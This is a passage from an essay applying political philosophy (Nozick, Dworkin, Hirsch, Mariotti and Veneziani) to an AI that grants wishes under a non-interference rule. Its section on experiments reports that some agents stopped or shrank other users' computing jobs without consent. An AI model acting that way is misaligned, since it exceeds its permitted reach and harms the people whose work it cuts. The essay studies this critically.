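So far the harm has been certain, but most acts carry only a risk of harm. A woman who drives to the shops, for example, might kill a pedestrian. If imposing any risk counts as interference, the AI must refuse almost every wish. If only actual harm counts, a man who plays Russian roulette on a stranger hasn't interfered with him as long as the gun doesn't fire.

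Nozick considered a threshold for risk, under which an act violates someone's rights if the probability of harm multiplied by its size exceeds some figure. He couldn't find a principled figure. In the natural-rights tradition he was defending, stealing even a penny violates the owner's rights, so a small certain harm already counts. He also saw that risks add up, much as the smoke does. Acts that each carry too little risk to worry anyone may be frightening together, but banning them all would be needlessly strict.

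Nozick's answer was to allow some acts that cross a person's boundary, provided that the person is compensated. Full compensation leaves the victim no worse off than he would have been without the act, though Nozick said he was "shamelessly" ignoring the difficulties with that baseline. This suits an AI that avoids comparing one person's utility with another's, because it need only check whether each victim is as well off by his own standards. In the first town, anyone who wanted a fire would pay 0.002 to each of 999 neighbours. The total is 1.998, the same as Pigou's tax, but the victims receive the money.

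Nozick himself raised several objections, including that full compensation can divide the gain unfairly. If one man would pay up to $10 to cross another's land, and the owner would accept $4, full compensation gives the owner $4 and leaves the whole $6 gain with the man who crossed. A fairer payment is the one they would have agreed on beforehand, but the best way to find that price is to let them negotiate.

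Fear is another difficulty. People who slip, break an arm and collect $2,000 may feel lucky. But if a stranger tells them he may break their arm next month, and will pay them $2,000 if he does, they will spend the month in dread. Where such attacks are legal, even people who are never attacked are afraid, and no attacker owes them anything. Nozick therefore wanted to prohibit feared acts outright. For other acts, he thought compensation without consent could be enough when asking first was impossible or very expensive, but he admitted he hadn't found a precise principle.

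Compensation works worst for death, because the driver can't repay a pedestrian she has killed. She could pay everyone she puts at risk, which Nozick thought fairer, but the cost of working out and making all those payments would be enormous. The legal philosopher Charles Fried suggested a simpler arrangement, in which people accept ordinary risks from one another in return for being allowed to impose them. This is probably close to how most people think about driving. Nozick objects that a child killed by a car has had no comparable benefit from the arrangement.

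Nozick tried to show that a minimal state could arise without violating anyone's rights. *The Background, Failure, and Aftermath of Nozick’s Attempt to Justify the State* (Warren, 2026) argues that the attempt fails at every step, and that a central problem is that Nozick implicitly uses a restricted conception of rights instead of an absolute one. Few people want an absolute right against every risk, so this problem may not trouble most readers. But an AI that compensated people for interference would no longer be following the original non-interference rule, because it would grant some wishes that interfere with people.

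### What changes if the AI can foresee distant effects?

Better prediction would solve part of the problem. Nozick gives the example of people with epilepsy, any one of whom might drive all his life without hurting anyone. A ban on their driving restricts the harmless ones too, because no one can identify them, so he thought those who gained safety from the ban should compensate them, for instance for the cost of taxis. An AI that could predict who would have a seizure at the wheel, and when, could let everyone else drive.

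The AI would also foresee harms that nobody else could. Suppose Clara asks for a delivery of bricks, and the AI sees that the lorry will hold up traffic for ten seconds, which will put a cyclist in front of a bus an hour later. A human builder who ordered the bricks would be blameless because he couldn't have known this, but the AI would know. It could delay the lorry, but that might put someone else in front of the bus. Over a long enough period, almost any act changes who has an accident, and so does refusing to act. So Cederborg's problem, that every option leaves someone worse off, arises even without zealots. The AI could choose the option with the fewest deaths, but it would then be weighing some people's lives against others'.

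With one AI, it is also easier to say who causes the smoke. When 1,000 people light their own fires, nobody harms anyone else by more than 0.002. When one AI lights them all, it harms each person by 1.998, enough to count as interference under almost any threshold. So the AI might ask what would happen if it granted every wish of the same kind. This test gives the right answer for the first town, but in the second it leads the AI to refuse every fire, when 250 would be best. The test also depends on what counts as the same kind of wish, since lighting a fire can be described as heating a house or spending an evening. Nozick met this problem when he tried to separate normal risky activities from abnormal ones, and observed that one could describe Russian roulette as a more dangerous way of "having fun".

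### Experiments with AI agents

AI agents acting for different people already share limited resources. *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) compared giving each simulated user in a group a separate agent with having a single agent serve the whole group. Each user had a request, and there wasn't enough of the shared resource for the agents to satisfy every request independently. The study tested up to five models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Alibaba in 77 scenarios across four settings, usually running each scenario 20 times per arrangement.

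The table gives average results for two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5, in that order. The separate agents could message one another.

| Shared resource | What the score measures | Separate agents | One agent for all |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overnight computing budget | Value of finished jobs, as a share of the best possible | 30%, 12% | 64%, 32% |
| Queue for adding code before a release | Value of code added in time, as a share of the best possible | 81%, 78% | 92%, 93% |
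| Full clinic calendar | Urgent patients seen in time, with the displaced patient rebooked | 70.5%, 65.3% | 84.3%, 74.2% |

In the fourth setting, agents arranged group meals and trips, and one user made a specific request, such as ordering only a side dish. The single agent honoured this request about twice as often as the separate agents. When the separate agents couldn't message one another, they rarely honoured it, and their scores on the computing budget fell to 7% and 2%.

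Much of the shortfall came from failures of coordination and had little to do with small harms adding up. In the computing setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen. In the meals and trips setting, agents often placed the order before seeing the message that contained the request. More capable agents might avoid these failures, but Johnson (2026) concludes in *Increasing intelligence in AI agents can worsen collective outcomes* that whether more sophisticated agents help or harm the group depends on how much capacity there is per agent.

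In the computing setting, OpenAI's and Alibaba's agents stopped or shrank other agents' jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. Runs with such interference usually scored higher than runs of the same scenario without it, as one would expect when demand exceeds the budget and nobody has the authority to drop the less important jobs. The difference doesn't prove that interference raised the scores, and Paliskara and colleagues regard the interference as undesirable for the users whose jobs were stopped.

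Separate agents could do well when something coordinated them. In the computing setting, Paliskara and colleagues added a team leader that had no jobs of its own and told it to rank jobs by value. Teams serving four or eight users then beat the single agent. Even giving each agent a different number can help. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) describes groups of nine agents that could complete at most eight jobs. With a model called Sol, groups completed an average of 7.25 jobs when each agent saw a different number, 6.00 when they saw no number, and 5.12 when they all saw the same one. The agents chose the most popular option about as often with different numbers as with a common one, so the different numbers helped by spreading those choices more evenly across the groups. Another model, Haiku, made the same choice whatever numbers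 it saw.

The numbers helped agents avoid interfering with one another, but agents couldn't use them to decide which job to drop when the budget was too small. In the code queue, the single agent put 97 to 100% of the pairs of changes it added in order of value, compared with 19 to 49% for the separate agents. To do this, it had to leave some users' requests until last or drop them, even though those requests interfered with other people no more than the ones it granted.

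## Who gets scarce goods and high status?

Suppose Ines and Raj both want to build a house on the last empty plot beside a lake. Nobody owns the plot yet. If the AI gives it to one of them, the other can't have it.

Mill wrote in *On Liberty* that anyone who wins a competitive examination or succeeds in an overcrowded profession gains from other people's wasted effort and disappointment. He thought the losers had no right to be spared this, because mankind does better when people pursue their aims without worrying about disappointing others. In his view, society should step in only if the winner used force, fraud or treachery. By this reasoning, neither Ines's nor Raj's disappointment is a reason to refuse the other. Mill could let them compete, but the AI also has a duty to provide, so it would owe the same plot to both of them unless it had a rule for fixing their shares.

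### How could the AI fix the shares?

The AI could give the plot to whoever asked first. It would then not have to judge people or their wishes, but it would reward the quick and the greedy. If Ines had asked for the whole lakeshore a minute before anyone else, she would own all of it, and people born later would have to rent from her. In *Why Left-Libertarianism Is Not Incoherent, Indeterminate, or Irrelevant*, Vallentyne, Steiner and Otsuka deny that a person gains full ownership of a natural resource by being the first to claim, discover or work on it. They are left-libertarians, who hold that people fully own themselves but that land, minerals and air belong to everyone in some egalitarian sense.

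The seventeenth-century philosopher John Locke put a condition on first come, first served, called the *Lockean proviso*. A person may take unowned land only if he leaves "enough and as good" for others. Taken strictly, this forbids all private land once land is scarce. Nozick showed why in *Anarchy, State, and Utopia*. Suppose Zoe finds no land left to take. The man who took the last plot left her without one, so he broke the proviso. The woman who took a plot just before him therefore left him nothing he could legitimately take, so she broke it too. The same reasoning applies to every earlier settler, back to the first.

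Nozick therefore required only that taking something leave others no worse off than if nobody had owned it. Under this rule, a man may not take the only water hole in a desert and charge what he likes. But Ines may take the whole lakeshore if her hotel there benefits each neighbour at least as much as walking by the water did. The condition is easy to meet, because a world without property would probably be very poor. An AI that applied it could let a few early claimants have nearly all the land, provided everyone else lived a little better than a hunter-gatherer.

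Vallentyne and colleagues describe several ways for everyone to own natural resources equally, with different consequences for the plot. If everyone may use land but nobody may take it, neither Ines nor Raj can fence off the plot. If building needs majority consent, the neighbours might vote for a meadow instead. Ines could also be free to take the plot as long as she paid everyone an equal share of its market value. If it was worth £100,000 and the community had 100 members, each member's share would be £1,000. Or people could be allowed to take only as much as left everyone an equally valuable opportunity for a good life, in which case someone with a disability might get more. Vallentyne and colleagues argue that owning one's own body doesn't settle the choice, because it is compatible with many ways of owning the rest of the world, including very unequal ones.

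Equal shares also require a way to compare plots, since an acre of lakeshore and an acre of marsh aren't worth the same. In *Global Equality of Resources and the Problem of Valuation*, Brown thinks the principle of equal natural resources isn't persuasive until its supporters can make such comparisons.

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin proposed dividing scarce goods by auction. He imagined shipwreck survivors on a desert island who each get the same number of clamshells and bid for everything on it. Prices move until everything has a buyer. The result passes Dworkin's *envy test*, which requires that nobody would swap their own bundle of goods for anyone else's. It passes because everyone has the same number of shells and faces the same prices, so anyone who preferred another person's bundle could have bought it. Course notes from Pomona College point out that people may still feel envious,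 since the test concerns only whether they would swap.

In the auction, a thing's value depends on how much other people want it. Pomona College's *Freedom, Markets, and Well-being* (2019) gives the example of a tiny flat in Manhattan equal in value to a large ranch in Wyoming. In another of its examples, Bob gets 4 baskets of eggs and John gets 2, while the 6 bottles of wine could be split with 1 for Bob and 5 for John, or 2 for Bob and 4 for John. Both results pass the envy test, so Dworkin could accept either. But if an AI ran the auction, its choice of prices would decide who got the extra bottle, and if John got it, Bob could fairly ask why.

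### Expensive tastes

Suppose ten people settle an island with 10 hectares of sunny slope and 75 hectares of flat land. Marta cares only about a wine that grows on the slope, and she needs 4 hectares to keep herself supplied. The other nine want some slope for their houses and are otherwise easy to please. Each of the ten has 100 shells. If the slope sells for 25 shells a hectare and the flat land for 10, all the land sells for 1,000 shells, and Marta can buy her 4 hectares with all her shells. If the others want the slope more, the prices might be 40 and 8. All the land still sells, but Marta can afford only 2.5 hectares and runs short of wine.

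The table below shows how the other rules would treat her. The last row adds a rule many egalitarians have considered, under which the AI makes everyone equally satisfied.

| Rule | What Marta gets |
|---|---|
| First come, first served | All 10 hectares of slope if she asks first, perhaps none if she asks last |
| Lockean proviso, taken strictly | 1 hectare of slope, since taking more would leave less than 1 for each of the others |
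| Nozick's version of the proviso | All 10 hectares if she asks first and the others are no worse off than on an unowned island |
| Equal shares of each kind of land | 1 hectare of slope and 7.5 of flat land |
| Dworkin's auction | 4 hectares of slope or 2.5, depending on how much the others want it |
| Equal satisfaction | 4 hectares of slope, and whatever else it takes to make her as satisfied as the others |

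If people can trade their equal shares, Marta does as well as she would in the auction. At prices of 25 per hectare for slope and 10 for flat land, she can trade her 7.5 hectares of flat land for 3 more hectares of slope, giving her 4 in total. At prices of 40 and 8, she can get 1.5 more, for a total of 2.5.

Dworkin thought it fair for Marta to run short of wine, because every hectare she takes is one that others go without. But he wanted to compensate people for disabilities such as blindness, through an imaginary insurance market in which they know what they want from life but not whether they will be disabled or lack skills that others will pay for. Pomona College's *Dworkin Notes for September 24* asks why people could insure against being blind but not against a taste for plovers' eggs. Dworkin answered, roughly, that people identify with their tastes and would not want to lose them.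 If Marta wished to be rid of her taste for the wine, he would treat it as a craving, and it might count as a handicap.

The philosopher G. A. Cohen (1989), in *On the currency of egalitarian justice*, objected that equality of resources doesn't fit its own underlying motivation. He took that motivation to be stopping bad luck from making some people worse off than others, and Marta didn't choose her palate any more than a blind man chose his eyes. According to Knight (2009), in *Egalitarian Justice and Valuational Judgment*, Cohen later came to think that people could be owed compensation even for some expensive tastes they had chosen, if those tastes rested on a judgement about what is valuable. On this view, Marta would have a claim if she had trained herself to love the wine because she thought it a great human achievement.

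If an AI's duty to satisfy wishes meant making everyone equally satisfied, people would gain by cultivating wishes that take more resources to satisfy, or by telling the AI that nothing less would do. Maximising total satisfaction would instead favour people whose wishes take fewer resources. A reader of *Freedom Is All We Need* asked whether a man whose freedom takes far fewer resources to provide than his neighbour's should get more of it. An AI that maximised the total would give him more, and Marta would come last. Dworkin's auction suits the non-interference rule better than either approach, because the AI wouldn't have to measure anyone's satisfaction. But the AI would then be giving people whatever they could buy with an equal share, and Marta would be right to say that this is less than she was promised under the rule.

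### Will AI make enough for everyone?

Some of these disputes would disappear if an AI could produce so much that nobody cared how large his share was. This is plausible for many goods. The economist Fred Hirsch, in *Social Limits to Growth* (1976), used the term "material economy" for the goods and services that people can keep producing with less and less labour and no loss of quality. Food, medicines, tuition and ordinary houses probably belong there if AI and robots do the work. Before Hirsch, the economist Roy Harrod distinguished "democratic wealth", which everyone could have, from "oligarchic wealth", which only a minority ever could. Tyssedal (2025), in *What is a positional good?*, reports that Harrod counted mansions as oligarchic because they needed so many servants. Robots could make that example out of date by doing the servants' work.

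Harrod's other examples included living in the best part of New York and owning old masterpieces. An AI can't make more of these, but it could offer substitutes, such as a second lake or a copy of a Vermeer that no expert could tell from the original. As Tyssedal notes, a fixed supply matters little in practice when good substitutes are available. Raj might be happy with the new lake, but Ines might still want the old one because her grandparents lived by it. Abundance in other goods could make her problem worse, because people who spend less on food and medicine can bid more for lakeshore. According to an essay at Econlib, technology makes most goods cheaper while positional goods become more expensive.

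Crowding also limits how many people can enjoy some places. Hirsch gave the example of an undiscovered tourist destination, which may remain just as beautiful after the tourists arrive but is no longer what they were looking for. If a thousand people each wish for a quiet afternoon on the same beach and an AI sends them all there at once, none of them will get one.

Other people's time is scarce too. A robot may be able to replace a surgeon, but it can't replace a particular singer for a fan who wants to have dinner with her. Giving a million fans an hour each would take her 114 years without sleep, and she may not want to meet them. Vallentyne and colleagues accept that full self-ownership means nobody can have a legally enforceable duty to provide highly desirable personal services, though they list this among its counterintuitive implications. In the singer's case, this implication seems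 right. The AI can grant her fans' wishes only with her consent, even if those wishes are harmless in themselves.

Over long periods, energy and matter also run short. Humanity uses about 20 terawatts of power, and about 174,000 terawatts of sunlight reach the Earth. If energy use grew by 2.3 per cent a year, it would exceed all of that sunlight in about 400 years, and the Sun's entire output in less than 1,400. Growth may stop long before then, but only if people stop wishing for things that need more energy. Some wishes, such as knowing as many digits of pi as possible, could use any amount.

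Plenty may also bring out disagreements that scarcity hides. People with very different values all want health and wealth today, because these are useful for almost anything. Forethought's *Convergence and Compromise* (2025) argues that this agreement will probably break down once people have as much health and wealth as they can use and turn to what they value for its own sake. Someone who wants as much pleasure as possible and someone who wants his wishes fulfilled would both like to be healthy. With enough technology, though, the first might choose a state of undifferentiated bliss in which he has hardly any wishes, and the second would regard that as a disaster. They could each go their own way, but they would still have to divide the energy and matter. This dispute would be far better than one about food, so abundance would help a lot, though it wouldn't remove the need to divide resources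 into shares.

### Goods that depend on rank

Suppose Raj wishes to be the richest person in his town. The AI can't make this wish easier to grant by producing more, because Raj wants everyone else to have less than he does. In *The Neglected Realm of Social Scarcity*, a chapter of his 1976 book, Hirsch argued that no amount of growth could satisfy people's desires for social distinction, exclusive access and positions of leadership.

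Hirsch coined the term *positional good* for any scarce good in fixed or nearly fixed supply, which would include the lake plot. Most economists now follow Robert Frank, who uses the term for a good whose value depends heavily on how it compares with others of its kind. On Frank's definition, the plot isn't positional for Ines if she would enjoy it just as much when everyone else had one. Being the richest person in town is positional on both definitions.

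Arithmetic limits how many people can rank above others. In a town of 1,001 people, at most 500 can have more than the median income, about 100 can be in the top tenth, and one can be first. Doubling everyone's income changes none of these numbers. Almost everyone can have more than the mean, but only if someone has less than the rest. If 999 people have £100 each and one has nothing, the mean is £99.90 and 999 people are above it. An AI that tried to grant as many wishes to be above the mean as possible would therefore have a reason to impoverish someone.

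Competition for rank can also use up resources without anyone gaining. Suppose two neighbours each wish for the taller house. The AI adds a storey to one, then two storeys to the other, and can continue until the bricks run out. Hirsch saw this in education. As more people compete for leadership jobs, each needs more years of study to get the same job. If an AI gave every applicant an excellent tutor, they would all do better in the examination, but the same number would get the jobs. They would know more, which is worth something, but they asked for jobs. Lee (2016), in *Fred Hirsch’s Social Limits to Growth*, accepts that some goods have an inherently limited supply but thinks Hirsch takes the idea in a needlessly gloomy direction.

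### How much do people care about rank?

Mill thought people cared a great deal about how their wealth compared with others'. *Relative Income and Happiness* (Ifcher, Zarghamee and colleagues, 2018) quotes his claim that "men do not desire merely to be rich, but richer than other men."

In the best-known test of this claim, *Is More Always Better?* (1998), Sara Solnick and David Hemenway surveyed 257 students and staff at Harvard's School of Public Health. They asked people to choose between earning $50,000 a year when others earned $25,000 and earning $100,000 when others earned $200,000, with money buying the same amount in both cases. About half chose the first option, giving up half the income to be ahead of others. For holidays, only about a fifth preferred two weeks when others had one over four weeks when others had eight. According to a summary at Overcoming Bias, attractiveness and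 intelligence were among the most positional goods in this survey, and health and safety were among the least positional in the pair's 2005 survey.

Larger incomes don't seem to change the answer much. A commenter on Overcoming Bias quotes what appears to be another of Solnick and Hemenway's questions, in which 48 per cent chose $200,000 when others earned $100,000, and 51 per cent chose $400,000 when others earned $800,000. Harvard Magazine reported that the two researchers wondered whether it is ever possible to help one person without hurting others. This doubt goes well beyond their results, since most respondents preferred the longer holiday.

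The Harvard sample was small and unrepresentative. Behringer, Endres and van Treeck (2024), in *Revisiting Positional Choice*, put similar questions to 1,552 people in Germany and let them state no preference. The income question offered €3,000 a month when others received €2,000, or €4,000 when others received €6,000. Only 32.8 per cent chose the smaller income that put them ahead, the highest share for any of the six goods. The share was 25.3 per cent for leisure and 16.4 per cent for debt. A child's IQ was the only item for which more people chose the higher rank than the higher amount. People who said they often compared themselves with others were more likely to choose rank for every item except debt, which suggests that the questions measure a concern with standing. Behringer and colleagues think the income figure may be too low, because people who feel short of money take the larger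 sum whatever others have.

Wanting to be richer than other people is also different from wanting to look richer. In *Feeling Rich or Looking Rich?*, Bottan, Perez-Truglia and colleagues (2025) tried to separate the two by asking 4,934 Americans to make choices like these. In the main version, the options differed in the person's own income, the average income in the country, and what others thought the person earned. On average, people would give up 0.259 per cent of their income to make others think it was 1 per cent higher, and 0.164 per cent to make the average income 1 per cent lower. A lower average also makes a person look richer, so the wish for others to be poorer may largely be a wish to look rich. Bottan and colleagues estimate that being richer than others matters at most 19.3 per cent as much as looking richer.

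These averages combine opposite wishes. Some people would pay to make their neighbours poorer, and others would pay to make theirs richer, perhaps because richer neighbours mean better public services. People wanted others to think their school grades were high, but on average they also wanted their classmates to do well.

The income results come from a version in which people predicted what most others would choose and received a bonus if they were right. When Bottan and colleagues asked people for their own preferences instead, people said on average that they would rather seem poorer. Bottan and colleagues plausibly attribute this to embarrassment about seeming vain. But the paid version reveals people's own wishes only if they use those wishes to predict others' choices, and earlier research found that most people think others care more about status than they themselves do. So the paid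 version could exaggerate concern with status as easily as the unpaid version could understate it.

Even the lowest of these figures would be a problem for an AI that served everyone. If one person in six wanted to be ahead, that would be over a billion people. If they mostly want to look successful, the AI can't satisfy them by privately assuring them that they are ahead. Giving them invented inferiors in private simulations would work only if they cared what those inferiors thought. The AI could deceive their real neighbours about their incomes, but if it did this for everyone, no one would look richer than anyone else.

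### What could the AI do about wishes for status?

The AI could help people compete in more contests. Nozick thought that a society could best avoid large differences in self-esteem if its members disagreed about which qualities mattered. One person could then be proud of her garden and another of his chess. If ten people take part in ten contests, and everyone has an equal and independent chance of winning each one, any given person has a 65 per cent chance of winning at least one. With thirty contests, the chance is 96 per cent. Small groups help too. Frank (2004), in *Does Rising Inequality Harm the Middle Class*, says that people care mostly about local comparisons, and quotes Bertrand Russell's remark that beggars envy beggars who earn more than they do, rather than millionaires.

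Many separate rankings would make more people happy, but only if they cared about the contests they could win and gave up wishing to be first overall, or first in whatever they happened to care about. Someone who wants to be admired for his looks won't be content to grow the best leeks. The evidence that people want to look successful also implies that they need an audience, and if there are thirty contests, fewer people will watch each one. Separate groups are also hard to maintain. Nozick imagined a man in an isolated village who can sink 15 basketball shots out of 150 when nobody else can sink more than one. He thinks he is very good until the professional player Jerry West turns up. An AI that put everyone in touch with everyone else would expose people in every village to this kind of comparison, and to prevent it the AI would have to keep people apart or hide things from them.

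The AI could also try to change what people want. If Raj asks for help to stop comparing himself with his brother, the AI can help him, because his wish is about his own life. But if the AI persuades him without being asked, it treats his wish as a fault to correct, when the rule was supposed to take people's wishes as they are. Changing people's feelings also wouldn't always help, because they often have practical reasons to care about rank. Frank gives the example of job candidates who buy expensive suits. A candidate who doesn't care about clothes still has to keep up with the others or accept a worse chance of getting the job. When they all spend more, their chances are the same as before and they have less money.

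Finally, the AI could decide that it has no duty to satisfy wishes for status. It would give Raj a larger house if he wanted one, but it would disregard his wish that the house be larger than his brother's, because that part of the wish is about what his brother may have. Mill's remarks on competitive examinations support this. If losers have no right to be spared disappointment, Raj has no right to his brother's defeat. This is probably the best of the replies, and most people would accept it when the only loss is hurt pride. But the AI would no longer be trying to satisfy everyone's wishes, only those that don't depend on someone else having less.

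Frank nearly agrees about hurt pride. He imagines one group that would pay up to $1,000 in total to wear purple shirts and another that would pay up to $2,000 not to see them. Banning the shirts looks efficient if the groups can't bargain, but he points out that the freedom to choose one's clothes has a value beyond purple shirts, and that the offended people may get used to them. He thinks it may be best to let people bear purely psychological harm themselves, because protecting them from it could encourage complaints.

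But Frank argues that many losses of rank count as harm under Mill's test because they do tangible damage. In the United States, a family usually needs an average-priced house to get its child into an average school. When the rich build larger houses, the people just below them do the same, and so on down the income scale. A family with no interest in keeping up must then spend more or send its child to a worse school. Similarly, Frank says that the driver of a small car is roughly five times as likely to die in a collision if the other vehicle is one of the heaviest.

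Frank and two colleagues looked for this effect in 181 American school districts. They measured inequality by dividing family income at the 95th percentile by median family income. When this ratio was one unit higher, the median house price was about $38,000 higher, after they allowed for median income, the share of retired people and spending on schools. Danville, Indiana, had a ratio of 4.62 and a median income of $30,680, and its median house cost $130,900. Mount Vernon, Illinois, had a ratio of 2.04 and a higher median income, $40,893, but its median house cost only $62,280. The comparison doesn't prove that inequality raised prices, because rich families may move to districts where houses are expensive for some other reason, such as a short commute to a city with good jobs.

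If Frank is even partly right, the AI can't grant each wish for a larger house without considering the comparisons people make. Each larger house does a little harm to many families, as each wood fire did in the smoky town. Like Pigou, Frank proposes a tax, in this case a higher rate of income tax on the highest earners. He prefers this to a commission that inspects building plans, because a family that badly wants a large house can still work more and buy one. But an income tax doesn't take into account why people want the house. A rich couple who need eight bedrooms for their eight children would pay as much as a couple with the same income who want eight bedrooms to outdo their neighbours.

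## Does non-interference dictate how to share?

The AI had to take every method of dividing the lakeshore and the vineyard from outside the non-interference rule. But the economists Marco Mariotti and Roberto Veneziani have shown that one way of stating non-interference leaves very little choice about how to share. Depending on how far its protection extends, it either puts the worst-off person first in every comparison or lets one person decide everything.

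Suppose an AI looks after an empty building in a village and can turn it into a workshop or a swimming pool. Nadia wants the workshop and Owen wants the pool. The workshop would give Nadia 10 units of welfare and Owen 4, while the pool would give Nadia 4 and Owen 9. If the AI maximizes total welfare, it will choose the workshop, which gives 14 units to the pool's 13.

Then Nadia develops arthritis in her hands. She would now get only 5 from the workshop, because she could do less there, and 3 from the pool. Owen's numbers stay the same, so the workshop gives (5, 4) and the pool gives (3, 9). The pool now has the higher total, 12 to 9, and the AI chooses it. Nadia still wants the workshop, and she can complain that the AI has turned against her because of an illness that affected nobody else.

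### Mill's idea as an axiom

Her complaint rests on a principle that Mariotti and Veneziani call Non-Interference and connect with Mill in *On the impossibility of complete Non-Interference in Paretian social judgements* (2013). Suppose society ranks an outcome *u* above an outcome *v*. One person's welfare then rises in both outcomes or falls in both, while everyone else's stays the same. This gives two new outcomes, *u*′ and *v*′. If that person is better off in *u*′ than in *v*′, society must not rank *v*′ above *u*′.

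Lombardi, Miyagishima and Veneziani (2014) point out in *Liberal Egalitarianism and the Harm Principle* that this gives each person only a weak veto. Nadia can't make the AI keep ranking the workshop first, because the AI may become indifferent between the workshop and the pool. She has no veto if her welfare rises in one outcome and falls in the other, or if she comes to prefer the pool. But she can have a veto even when the two changes differ in size. She lost 5 with the workshop and only 1 with the pool, which is why adding up welfare led the AI to switch.

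Mariotti and Veneziani apply the axiom to *orderings*. An ordering ranks every pair of outcomes consistently, allowing ties. If it ranks *u* above *v* and *v* above *w*, it also ranks *u* above *w*. In their framework the ranking depends only on each person's welfare, so it isn't affected by who owns the building or what anyone has promised.

### The full axiom produces a dictator

*Weak Pareto*, the Pareto principle applied to welfare, requires that an outcome that is better for everyone rank higher. Mariotti and Veneziani prove that, with a finite number of people, any ordering that satisfies both Weak Pareto and Non-Interference must be dictatorial. This means that whenever one particular person is better off in *u* than in *v*, *u* ranks higher, however much everyone else loses.

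The two-person case shows why. Suppose the AI sides with Nadia in a single dispute and ranks (6, 2) above (3, 7), where Nadia's welfare is listed first and Owen's second. Now raise Nadia's welfare to 9 in the first outcome and 8 in the second. She still prefers the first, so the AI must not rank (8, 7) above (9, 2), even though Owen has 5 units at stake and Nadia has only 1.

Owen doesn't get his way even if he has more at stake. Suppose the AI ranked (3, 100) above (6, 3), siding with Owen because he had so much to gain. If his welfare then fell from 100 to 7 in the first outcome and from 3 to 2 in the second, the result would be the original dispute, in which the AI sided with Nadia. Owen prefers 7 to 2, so the AI would have turned against him after a change that affected nobody else. The axiom forbids this, so the AI can't rank (3, 100) above (6, 3).

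Repeating such steps shows that Owen never wins a dispute with Nadia. He can't tie one either. If the AI ranked two disputed outcomes equally, we could take a tiny amount of welfare from both people in the outcome that Nadia favours. That outcome would then rank below Owen's by weak Pareto. Nadia would still prefer it, so Owen would have won a dispute, which we have just ruled out.

The AI also can't avoid choosing a dictator by calling every dispute a tie. Nadia and Owen disagree about (2, 8) and (5, 4), and also about (5, 4) and (1, 7). If both disputes were ties, (2, 8) would be exactly as good as (1, 7), although both of them are better off in (2, 8). So the AI has to take someone's side at least once, and after that it has to take the same side every time. The conditions in Kenneth Arrow's better-known theorem about voting also imply a dictator.

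The result depends on the number of people being finite. In *Liberal approaches to ranking infinite utility streams*, Alcantud constructs an ordering for an endless line of people that meets the full axiom and weak Pareto without a dictator. It first compares the outcomes' long-run levels, meaning the lowest level to which welfare keeps returning however far along the line one looks. If these are equal, the first person's welfare decides. This is only a slight improvement on dictatorship, because the long-run levels are always equal when two outcomes differ for a finite number of people, even eight billion.

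### Protecting people only from losses

Nadia's complaint would be weaker if her luck had improved. In *'Non-interference' implies equality* (2009), Mariotti and Veneziani had already studied a condition that covers only losses, which they called the Harm Principle after Mill's. It requires society to rank the two new outcomes as the person who suffered the loss does. Lombardi and colleagues use a less demanding version, the Weak Harm Principle, which is Non-Interference restricted to losses. It allows society to become indifferent but not to reverse its ranking.

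They combine it with two familiar requirements. *Strong Pareto* ranks one outcome above another if someone is better off in it and nobody is worse off. *Anonymity* makes two outcomes equally good if they differ only in who has which level of welfare, so (3, 1) is as good as (1, 3). The only ordering that meets all three requirements is *leximin*, which compares the worst-off person in each outcome, then the next worst-off if there is a tie, and so on.

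Leximin gives Nadia no cause for complaint. Before her illness, the lowest number is 4 with either the workshop or the pool, so leximin compares the next lowest, which is 10 with the workshop and 9 with the pool, and selects the workshop. After her illness, the lowest number is 4 with the workshop and 3 with the pool, so leximin selects the workshop again.

To see why no other rule works, suppose an AI meets the three requirements but ranks (9, 1) above the more equal (3, 4). Nadia then suffers a loss in both outcomes, which turns (9, 1) into (3, 1) and (3, 4) into (2, 4). She still prefers the first, so the Weak Harm Principle forbids the AI from ranking (2, 4) above (3, 1). But by anonymity (3, 1) is as good as (1, 3), and both people are better off in (2, 4) than in (1, 3), so strong Pareto requires the AI to rank (2, 4) above (3, 1).

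A tie between (9, 1) and (3, 4) fails for nearly the same reason. If Nadia's 3 is lowered to 2.5, strong Pareto puts (2.5, 4) below (3, 4) and therefore below (9, 1). Lowering her 9 to 3 and her 2.5 to 2 then leads to the same contradiction. The AI must therefore rank (3, 4) above (9, 1), as leximin does. With more people, the argument takes more steps, but each works the same way.

Leximin is very demanding. It ranks a world in which everyone has 2 above a world in which one person has 1 and eight billion people have 100. Lombardi and colleagues also extend the result to an endless series of generations. Suppose our generation is at 3 and every later one will be at 5. If dropping to 2 would let us raise all the others to 50, leximin would still rank the sacrifice as a change for the worse.

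Leximin is also sensitive to small errors. It ranks (0.01, 5) above (0, 10), but (0, 10) above (0, 5), so an AI that misjudged Nadia's welfare by a hundredth of a unit could wrongly give or deny Owen 5 units. Lombardi and colleagues show that if the ranking must not jump in this way, and if weak Pareto replaces strong Pareto, the result is *maximin*. This rule ranks outcomes only by the welfare of the worst-off person, and economists use it to represent Rawls's principle that inequalities should benefit those with least. But maximin treats (0, 5) and (0, 10) as equally good, so the AI would have no reason to give Owen the extra 5 even though doing so would not make Nadia worse off.

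### Why gains can't have the same protection

Leximin fails the full axiom because a rise in someone's welfare can reverse the ranking against them. Suppose Nadia is so ill that the workshop gives her and Owen (2, 5) and the pool gives them (1, 9). Leximin ranks the workshop first because its lowest number is higher. A new drug then raises Nadia's welfare, so the outcomes become (8, 5) with the workshop and (7, 9) with the pool. Owen would now be the worst off with the workshop, at 5, while nobody would be below 7 with the pool. Leximin therefore ranks the pool first, even though Nadia would still be better off with the workshop.

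An ordering can protect people's gains instead of their losses. Lombardi and Veneziani (2009), in *An Impossibility Result for Social Welfare Relations in Infinitely-Lived Societies*, show that protecting gains leads to *leximax*, which compares the best-off person in each outcome first. They prove it for infinitely many generations, and report that Mariotti and Veneziani had proved it for finite societies. Leximax would have chosen the pool for Nadia and Owen both before and after the drug, because Owen's 9 is the highest number each time. But it fails the test that leximin passed, because it ranks (10, 4) above (4, 9) and then, after Nadia's arthritis, ranks (3, 9) above (5, 4).

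So two principles that look like halves of the same idea lead to opposite ways of sharing. Leximin ranks (5, 5) above (1, 9), and leximax does the reverse. No ordering can protect both gains and losses while meeting strong Pareto and anonymity. Most people would probably give up protecting gains, since Nadia's claim to the workshop was strong partly because she was ill.

### Is the equality already in the assumptions?

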